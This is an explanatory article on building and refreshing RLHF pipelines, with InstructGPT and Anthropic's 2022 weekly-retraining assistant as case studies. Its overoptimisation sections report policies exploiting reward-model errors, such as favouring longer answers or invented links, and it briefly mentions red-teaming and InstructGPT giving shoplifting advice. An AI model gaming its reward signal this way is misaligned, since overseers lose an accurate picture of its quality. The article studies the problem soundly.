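# Supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF in production: how the pipeline is built and kept up to date

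## The four stages and why they are repeated

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It follows pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. In SFT, developers train it further on a much smaller collection of good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this sequence standard in 2022, and companies that run chat assistants, coding tools and shopping search have since adapted it to products that keep changing.

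The recipe has four stages. In SFT, the model learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. People then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those marks to score any answer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the SFT model so that its answers score higher, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. (Many accounts treat the comparisons and the reward model as one stage and count three.) *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds evaluation at the end, after which developers collect new failure cases and repeat the process.

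### Demonstrations

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Nathan Lambert gives an example in his online textbook, the *RLHF Book*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, some dated notices and a deadline in an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which went through post-training (all training after pretraining), names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

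SFT trains the model to answer questions. Its training data consists of prompts paired with demonstrations, and the resulting model responds in the same way. As in pretraining, the algorithm raises the probability of each next token, but the text now consists of questions and good answers.

Training a model to imitate demonstrations has limits. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they write that a basic fault of the imitation objective is that it does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a slightly different synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce every demonstration, including the poor ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that good demonstrations are expensive to write, and that for qualities such as tone or politeness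 it is hard to name a single correct answer to copy.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two answers and a label for the answer that a person judged better. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer and could indicate this without writing anything. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

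Supervised fine-tuning comes first because the later stages depend on the quality of the model's answers. A labeller who has to choose between two rambling continuations of a question can pick the less bad one, but the choice carries little information about what a good answer looks like. Fine-tuning gives labellers better answers to compare. Reinforcement learning also needs the model to produce some good answers before it can reward them.

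Comparisons can add a great deal to SFT. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model about ten times the size. Part of this advantage came from the feedback models' longer summaries, and controlling for length reduced it by roughly five points. The labels also took thousands of hours, and the team could not afford an equal quantity of high-quality demonstrations as a baseline. The result therefore shows that comparisons improve a model that has already had SFT, but not that they improve it more than demonstrations that take the same number of hours to write.

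A label records only which answer won. To turn wins into scores, most pipelines use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 differ by 1, and the formula turns that difference into a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer. The reward model itself is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that puts out one number in place of a next-token prediction. Training adjusts it to reduce the average of this loss over all the pairs:

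loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses, and training corrects them most strongly.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so a score means nothing on its own, and raw scores from last month's reward model cannot be compared with this month's. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes a single scale of quality. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that this assumption is unreasonable when developers pool labels from many raters. If half the raters want brevity and half want detail, a single score can only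 be a compromise between them.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

From here on the model in training goes by the name of the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing answers. The algorithm draws prompts, generates answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model and shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Unchecked, it would follow the scores anywhere. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the training maximises the average of

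r(x, y) − β × log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the policy, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, and β is the weight of the penalty. The log-ratio, averaged over the policy's answers, equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

At a weight of 0.1, an answer that scores 2.0 and has a log-ratio of 5 nets 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. A log-ratio of 5 means that the policy is about 148 times as likely to give the answer as the reference model was. A second answer that scores only 1.8 but has a log-ratio of 1 nets more, at 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. The two tie at a weight of 0.05, and below that the first answer nets more. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from a course on RLHF, gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range, so an ordinary choice of weight can decide which answer the training favours.

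Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one narrow type of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those in the reward model's training data. The second purpose matters more for maintenance.

Most of this training uses one of two algorithms in practice. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) clips its updates so that no single batch moves the policy far, and it trains a separate value network to estimate the reward still to come at each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also clips its updates, but it saves substantial memory by dropping the value network. Instead, it samples several answers to each prompt and rates each answer against the group's average. For a policy of seven billion parameters, Lambert counts four networks in memory under PPO (policy, value network, reference model and reward model), which take up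 about 56 gigabytes before adding the memory used for training itself.

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it generally works better in practice than training the model directly on the preference pairs. This is puzzling because, as Swamy and colleagues point out, the reward model is learned from those same pairs, so it can lose information but not add any. They prove that both methods end at the same policy under idealised conditions, where reward models and policies can express the same range of functions. The explanation they find best supported for the practical difference is that judging an answer is often simpler to learn than producing one. The pairs are enough to learn a fairly simple judge, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that such a judge would rate highest. They claim only that their experiments found less evidence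 against this explanation than against its rivals, and it applies only to tasks where judging is easier than producing.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues use the exact solution to the penalised objective, in which the best policy gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this shows that an answer's reward equals β times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The log-ratio can then replace the score in the loss, and training on the pairs makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In tests on models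 of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO. Later comparisons are generally less favourable to DPO, but they do not all agree. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) compared the two methods on summarisation. With a one-billion-parameter model, DPO had a win rate of 44% and PPO 63%, but with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO had 65% and PPO 47%.

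Rejection sampling is simpler still. The current model generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers keep the highest-scoring one as a new demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. This method needs a reward model but no reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers can also use the selection step without further training, which is called best-of-N.

### Automatic checks

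In 2026, developers often train correctness with a program instead of SFT, so "SFT for correctness and preferences for quality" describes the recipe only roughly. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists among the typical checks exact-match answers in mathematics and unit tests for code, which run the model's code and return pass or fail. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, assigns form to SFT, taste to preference tuning, and judgment "against a *program*" to this newer method.

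Developers combine the methods in different ways. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, then three rounds of reinforcement learning almost entirely on checkable reasoning tasks, and finally a short RLHF stage for chat and style. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers used no reward model because a program could check the response to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data, and a reward model's noise could have obscured the signal. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee's developers used checks for tasks with an objective test and a reward model for the rest. Preferences also carry information about correctness. In the PRISM example, the labeller was choosing between a right president and a wrong one. For open-ended requests, though, no program can check the response, so developers still use a reward model to score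 it.

### Overoptimisation

The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning to raise its score can exploit the model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, each with a different penalty weight, and asked people to compare the results with the human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, predicted preference kept rising while actual preference fell, an effect called overoptimisation, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices. One such error in the project's reward models was a bias towards length. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time.

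Ackermann and colleagues explain the pattern as a shift in distribution. The reward model learned from the SFT model's answers, but as training goes on, the policy gives different answers, and the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data. Even unlimited labels on the SFT model's answers would not fix this. If a reward model could reproduce human judgment perfectly, it would not matter which answers it learned from. Because it cannot, training fits it as closely as possible to the answers in its data and leaves larger errors on other answers, including those the policy moves toward.

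To test the idea, they kept the old labels and retrained the reward model partway through, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was more likely to produce. They also updated the reference model to match the current policy. On summarisation with the one-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 63% under ordinary PPO to 74%, as judged by a larger reward model instead of people. In a separate single run, updating the reference model alone produced about two thirds of the gain, which leaves a smaller share for the retrained reward model.

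The KL penalty slows overoptimisation without removing its cause. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), found that in their experiments the penalty acted much like stopping training early, with the policy moving less far along the same curve. They warn that this finding may depend on the settings. A stronger penalty also blocks real improvements that lie far from the reference model. To move the policy further safely, developers need a reward model that is accurate on the answers the policy now gives, and the direct way to get one is to have people compare those answers.

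### Two reasons for a refresh

The stages have been repeated since early in the method's history. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that data collection, reward modelling and policy training "can be repeated iteratively", and they alternated between collecting a large batch of new labels and retraining on everything collected so far. A refresh is one such round for a model already in use, and there are two reasons to run one.

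The stages may need repeating because the policy has changed. After a round of training, the deployed model gives answers that its reward model was not trained to judge, and further training against the same reward model risks overoptimisation. The stages may also need repeating because the users or the product have changed. People bring new kinds of request, the company adds a feature, or the standard for a good answer shifts, and the model can become outdated even though its parameters stay the same. SFT does not prevent this. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model trained on a fixed set of demonstrations does not adapt to evolving preferences unless someone retrains it.

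*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) separates these causes mathematically. It shows that the error introduced by a flawed reward model is at most the reward model's typical error on its own training data, multiplied by a coverage factor. The coverage factor is at most a prompt factor multiplied by a policy factor. The prompt factor depends only on how the mix of prompts has changed since labelling, and the policy factor depends only on how far the policy has moved from the models that wrote the labelled answers.

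For example, suppose coding questions made up 10% of the labelled prompts but now make up 40% of use, and nothing else differs. The prompt factor is the square root of 0.4²/0.1 + 0.6²/0.9, or about 1.41, so the ceiling on the error rises by 41% even though the model has not changed. The actual error may hardly change. If a new feature brings in requests with no counterpart among the labelled prompts, the theory does not limit the error.

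The analysis assumes that the true standard of quality doesn't change, but for a product it might. When users come to want shorter answers, or a company rewrites its guidelines, some of the old labels become wrong. Adjusting for prompts or policies won't correct them, so people have to make new judgments.

The two problems need different remedies. If the policy has moved, the team needs new comparisons of its current answers but may be able to reuse the old prompts. If the requests have changed, the team needs new prompts, and perhaps new demonstrations if the SFT model handles them badly. Both problems can appear as the same fall in satisfaction. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and looking for answers with unusually high reward but weak independent support. These checks can reveal a problem but not always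 its cause. A more specific test, which follows from the mathematics of Tang and colleagues, is to have people label the current model's answers to old prompts and the old model's answers to new ones, then see on which set the reward model agrees with them less.

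## InstructGPT, 2022: one pass through the stages

In 2021 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model and receive a continuation. Customers often had to rework a prompt until the continuation did the task they wanted. With InstructGPT, OpenAI tried to make the same model follow plain requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They took the method Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries and applied it to nearly everything customers asked for.

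### Where the prompts came from

Customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3, so contractors wrote the first training prompts. These included arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks based on uses that applicants had described when joining the API's waitlist. OpenAI fine-tuned a first model on demonstrations for these prompts and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers tried it in the Playground, a web page for testing models, and what they typed there became the main source of prompts for the next models.

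Each time users switched to an InstructGPT model, an alert told them that OpenAI might train on their prompts. The team left out data from customers' live applications because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. They removed prompts that shared a long opening, kept at most about 200 per user and filtered out personal information. They also split the data by user, so the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

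| Training set | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Human work on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | None |

The SFT figure of about 13,000 prompts overstates their variety, since the team built several training examples from one instruction by swapping the worked examples inside it. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. But against the model trained on the demonstrations, the FLAN version won only 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version 26.8%. The public collections lean towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while about 57% of the API prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

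### The labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It screened candidates on how often they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, and on how well they wrote demonstrations for sensitive prompts. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement and a demonstration score of 6 out of 7. Candidates also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The contractors it hired worked from written instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

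These labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without screening and used only for evaluation, agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. Neither figure is low for this kind of work, since the researchers on the summarisation project had agreed with each other 73% of the time. Still, a different labeller would have made the opposite choice in roughly one comparison in four.

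### Training the three models

SFT ran for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. After the first, the model had begun to overfit: its predictions of demonstrations outside the training set were getting worse. Training would normally stop there, but further epochs kept raising both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so the team continued and chose the final checkpoint by reward model score. The supervised model used as the baseline in the evaluations therefore depended partly on the comparisons used to train the reward model.

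For the reward model, labellers ranked several answers at once because this was quicker than judging pairs. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each answer appears in several pairs, so when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, an answer could be used in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting. It also saved computation, since the model processed each of nine answers once instead of two answers for each of 36 pairs.

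Policies of all three sizes trained against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175B reward model could predict labels somewhat better, but its training was unstable, which was also a problem for PPO's value network because that network starts as a copy of the reward model. The larger model would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed, and early experiments with 6B reward models gave equally strong policies. In a cross-validation test, 6B reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, about as often as one labeller agreed with another.

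Reinforcement learning began from a separate supervised model, trained for two epochs on the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The policy generated 256,000 answers to the 31,000 customer prompts, about eight per prompt, in batches of 512. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.02. When the team varied the weight, labellers' ratings were highest at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2.

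### PPO's clipped update

Generating answers is expensive, so it pays to take several training steps on each batch. The danger is that the batch came from the policy as it was before the first step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated steps on the same data often change a policy so much that they wreck it. Their remedy uses two quantities for each token. The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. The advantage A estimates how much better things turned out than the value network predicted. Training maximises the average of

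min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip holds ρ within the stated limits. With ε at 0.2, which is also InstructGPT's setting, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +1. Raising the probability to 0.12 brings both the ratio and the objective to 1.2. Raising it to 0.15 brings the ratio to 1.5, but the objective stays at 1.2, so the further increase gains nothing. With an advantage of −1, the gain stops once the probability has fallen to 0.08. Taking the minimum matters when a step has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of the token with the negative advantage has risen to 0.15, the unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, so the next step still pushes the probability back down.

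Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version that clipped at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. The version with neither averaged −0.39, mostly because training on one task ended with a policy far worse than random. These were small networks trained to control robots, so the exact ranking may not carry over to language models.

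InstructGPT used both clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from where it was at the start of the current batch, and this limit resets with every batch. Ten batches that each raise a token's probability by a factor of 1.2 multiply it by about six without clipping ever taking effect. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the fixed supervised model, so it grows as these small changes add up.

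### Losses on public benchmarks

Training on customer prompts made the model worse at some other tasks, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. The scores below are for the 175B models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
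| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On the first three tests, most of the damage appears with reinforcement learning, not SFT. The team addressed it with PPO-ptx, the version usually called InstructGPT. Alongside each PPO update, the model trained on next-token prediction over text from GPT-3's pretraining data. It trained on eight pretraining examples for every answer it wrote, and the team multiplied the gradients from those examples by 27.8. Adding the pretraining data doubled the training time and barely changed labellers' preferences.

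PPO-ptx only partly repaired the drop in benchmark scores. Without worked examples in the prompt, the 175B PPO-ptx model scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. PPO-ptx still worked better than the obvious alternative, a stronger KL penalty. On the 1.3B model, the team raised the penalty's weight to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, and measured the divergence from the original GPT-3. The benchmark scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. A plausible reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customer prompts, so it does little to preserve the model's behavior on other kinds of text.

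### What people preferred

In the main evaluation, labellers compared each model's answers with those of the 175B SFT model, using prompts from customers not represented in the training data. By this measure, the 1.3B InstructGPT beat the 175B GPT-3, which has the same architecture but is more than a hundred times its size.

The test prompts gave InstructGPT an advantage, since people had written them for a model that follows instructions. To check for this, the team also tested GPT-3 with a prefix before each prompt that steered it into following instructions. Two authors had each spent an hour looking for the best prefix. The team also repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. InstructGPT stayed ahead in both checks. With both models at 175B parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time,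 so the prefix closed a good part of the gap.

SFT improved the model beyond what the prefix could do, and reinforcement learning clearly improved it again, with the 175B InstructGPT winning 73.4% of comparisons with the 175B SFT model. As with the summarisation models, though, the team did not test spending the extra labelling hours on more demonstrations for SFT instead, so the better use of labellers' time remains unknown. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and PPO-ptx took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. In OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike infer from such proportions that the process mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

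The evidence on truthfulness is more mixed. On tasks such as summarisation, where answers should use only information from the prompt, labellers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from SFT, but there are scores for each stage on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. An automatic grader judged 25% of the 175B GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 27% after SFT, 75% after PPO and 69% after PPO-ptx. These scores attribute nearly all the gain to reinforcement learning, but they overstated PPO's gains, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge in thanking two of the benchmark's creators for pointing this out. They describe the improvement in human ratings as small but significant. The 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same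 size.

### The models customers received

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022. In a footnote to the announcement, it noted that the deployed versions were trained on the same feedback data by a "slightly different" method. Many users missed this, and one spent months attributing the odd habits of text-davinci-002, one of the deployed models, to RLHF before posting a correction on a forum, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*.

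OpenAI later published the method in an index of its models, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) summarises. Text-davinci-002 was fine-tuned on demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) gives the same account of text-davinci-001. This method is close to rejection sampling, except that people select the answers instead of a reward model. Only text-davinci-003, from November 2022, used PPO against a reward model. The InstructGPT product therefore ran at first on a simpler method than the research pipeline that other companies copied.

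### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues identify the groups whose judgment shaped the model, and do not claim to have aligned it with human values in general. Labellers wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. Researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled hard cases. Customers chose the prompts, but they were unrepresentative because OpenAI employees had seeded the waitlist. Of 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Magee, Arora and Munn (2022), in *Structured Like a Language Model*, give more weight to the researchers' judgment, because the screening had selected labellers for agreement with them.

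Some evidence suggests that the result was not specific to these 40 people. The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. When the team trained reward models on four fifths of the labellers and tested them on the rest, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. But both tests used labellers from the same vendors, so they provide little evidence about people outside that workforce. Only one labeller judged most comparisons, so disagreements between labellers would not show up there.

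Some of InstructGPT's faults seem to follow from what labellers had to reward. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. The team suspects it hedged because labellers were told to favour humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model learned that preference. Labellers also put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, though they reversed that order in the final evaluations. The model accordingly gave advice on shoplifting when asked. The team considers this willingness to follow harmful requests perhaps its greatest limitation.

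### What later developers kept and dropped

The single pass was the first part of the InstructGPT pipeline to be dropped. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the comparisons, reward model and policy could be renewed continuously, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models and some from PPO models. Anthropic was already collecting preferences in repeated rounds in 2022.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the later changes. Tülu 3 (2024) replaced the reward model and PPO with DPO, followed by reinforcement learning against automatic checks. DeepSeek R1 (2025) trained mainly against such checks. None of the later recipes the survey outlines includes pretraining updates during reinforcement learning, though outlines this brief could easily omit them. GRPO kept clipping, but newer work such as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language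 Models* (2026) proposes doing without it.

Several 2026 recipes train a specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, instead of taking one model through all the stages. Each specialist still goes through SFT and then reinforcement learning. A single general model then writes its own answers and learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities at each token.

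## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: retraining about once a week

OpenAI ran InstructGPT's stages once, whereas Anthropic replaced its assistant's reward model and policy about once a week, using comparisons of the newest policies' answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) calls this iterated online RLHF and is the first detailed account of a refresh on a regular schedule. The weekly phase lasted about five weeks, and the users were crowdworkers, not the public. Most of the data came from models with 52 billion parameters.

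### Starting from a prompt

Anthropic started with a long prompt instead of having people write thousands of demonstrations. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that a pretrained model acts much like an assistant if its input opens with examples of one. Their prompt was 14 invented conversations, totalling about 4,600 words, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without trying to optimise it.

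A prompt of that length fills much of the model's context window and adds computation to every answer. Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations would avoid this, but it has a different effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. If the list is in the prompt, the model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning the model on the list, without putting it in the prompt, doesn't make the model likely to begin with 64.

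Their solution, context distillation, trains a model to respond without the prompt as it would have responded with it. If C is the prompt, X is any other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training, the loss is

KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

For the 2022 assistant, the team placed the prompt before equal shares of pretraining data and Stack Exchange questions and answers formatted as conversations. They ran the original model on this text and stored its probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each position. The model in training then learned to match those probabilities on the same text without the prompt. Little was lost in distillation, since contractors in the 2021 tests chose the fully prompted model over the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

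Distillation resembles SFT in that the model learns to match a target, but the targets are a model's probabilities rather than answers people wrote. Bai and colleagues consider distillation much closer to prompting and say they fine-tuned purely with reinforcement learning. The 14 conversations are demonstrations of a sort, but far fewer than the roughly 13,000 InstructGPT used.

By December 2022 Anthropic had dropped distillation too. It started RLHF directly from pretrained models, because reinforcement learning improved the models so much more that distillation made little difference (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, *Constitutional AI*). This counts against the claim that SFT must come first, but it does not show that a pretrained model would have been enough from the beginning, since the reward models in those runs had learned from conversations with earlier assistants. Labellers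 still needed reasonable answers to compare, and in 2022 the distilled prompt supplied them. Neither project compared starting with demonstrations to starting without them, so demonstrations might still have saved time or produced a better model.

### One cycle

Anthropic found about 30 regular crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They talked to the models about any task that could be done in text. At each turn, a worker saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that answer. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. The team discarded comparisons where the worker had only the weakest preference.

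Anthropic selected workers for the quality and variety of their writing, not for the accuracy of their labels. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with InstructGPT and the earlier summarisation project. They hoped a large and varied dataset would compensate. They also found the usual quality checks hard to apply because each conversation was different, workers who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, and frequent model updates kept changing the answers workers had to judge.

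The comparisons came from three generations of models. In red-teaming, workers tried to provoke harmful answers.

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model with rejection sampling, usually the best of 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, replaced about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

In the weekly phase, the team added the new comparisons to all the earlier ones and trained new reward models on the whole collection. The team had first trained these models on public data that reflects people's preferences, taken from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. Askell and colleagues had found that this stage reduces the number of comparisons a reward model needs, which is useful when only a few thousand arrive each week.

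The team then trained a new policy against the new reward model, starting from the context-distilled model rather than the previous week's policy. Restarting repeats work, but it discards any bad behavior the previous policy learned from a flawed reward model. Bai and colleagues did not try continuously updating a single model, which other researchers have since simulated.

The KL penalty had little effect in these runs. Its weight was 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's, and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1. Bai and colleagues suspect they could have left it out. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers therefore depended largely on the new comparisons.

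The team usually used several policies at once, taken from different points in training and from different weeks. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers a policy gives, so comparisons from a single policy would have had little variety. Using several also let the team measure progress, because each worker's choice between answers from two policies counted towards those policies' win rates as well as adding to the training data.

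### Why old reward models were not enough

Reward models trained on the helpfulness data were well calibrated. When the gap between two scores implied that people would prefer one answer 80% of the time, people preferred it about 80% of the time. But when both answers scored highly, the reward models picked the preferred one less reliably. The final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the distilled model, 70% on those from rejection sampling and 67% on those from the weekly policies. Good answers are harder to tell apart, and their scores are closer together, so some of this decline would occur even with unlimited data. But the early datasets also contained few very good answers, and new comparisons could fix that.

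To see whether policies exploited the weakness, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons from the first two generations in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the policy's answers. To make the two sets of scores comparable, they shifted each to average zero on a shared set of answers.

The two 52-billion-parameter reward models agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that reward model. Larger reward models were less susceptible to this.

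This test needs no new human labels, but it can miss errors that both reward models share. For example, crowdworkers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. Both halves of the data would contain that preference, so both reward models would give higher scores to answers with invented links. Training may therefore have gone wrong before the two scores separate.

A larger problem appeared when crowdworkers compared the final policies, because the reward model had predicted considerably bigger improvements than the workers' choices showed. Much of the gap arose because the conversations in training differed from those in the workers' tests. In training, the policy wrote only the last answer in a conversation that other models had produced, while in the tests the competing policies wrote every answer. When the team used the reward model to score the workers' conversations,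 its predictions came much closer to their choices.

A smaller part may come from adding up score differences. If answer A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 above C, then A should beat B about 88% of the time, and B should beat C just as often. A's total lead of 4 points over C implies a 98% win rate, but people's real preferences are probably less lopsided.

### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

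During much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. A policy that has gained one point at a divergence of 4 should have gained a total of two points at about 16 and three at about 36.

Bai and colleagues explain why the gain in reward grows as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Let d be the size of a small change to the policy. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum at the starting policy and grows as d² nearby. The reward is not at a maximum there, because nobody had optimised the starting model for it, so it grows in proportion to d.

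The argument applies only to small changes, so the relation lasting this long suggests that the policy stays fairly near its starting point. Bai and colleagues speculate that training in this phase concentrates the model on behaviour it already had, and that new skills might show up as a departure from the line. The lines for different model sizes were also roughly parallel, which might let developers estimate the results of an expensive run from a cheaper one.

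The relation matters for a refresh because each extra point of reward requires a larger move away from the answers in the old labels. In the example, compared with the first point, the second takes three times as much divergence and the third takes five times as much.

### Fresh data against old data

To compare models, Anthropic converted workers' choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. By this measure, workers clearly preferred the models from the weekly phase to those trained only on the first two generations of data. This result doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data, because the newer models also had about 20% more comparisons, their reward model could process twice as much text, and PPO made four passes over each batch instead of one.

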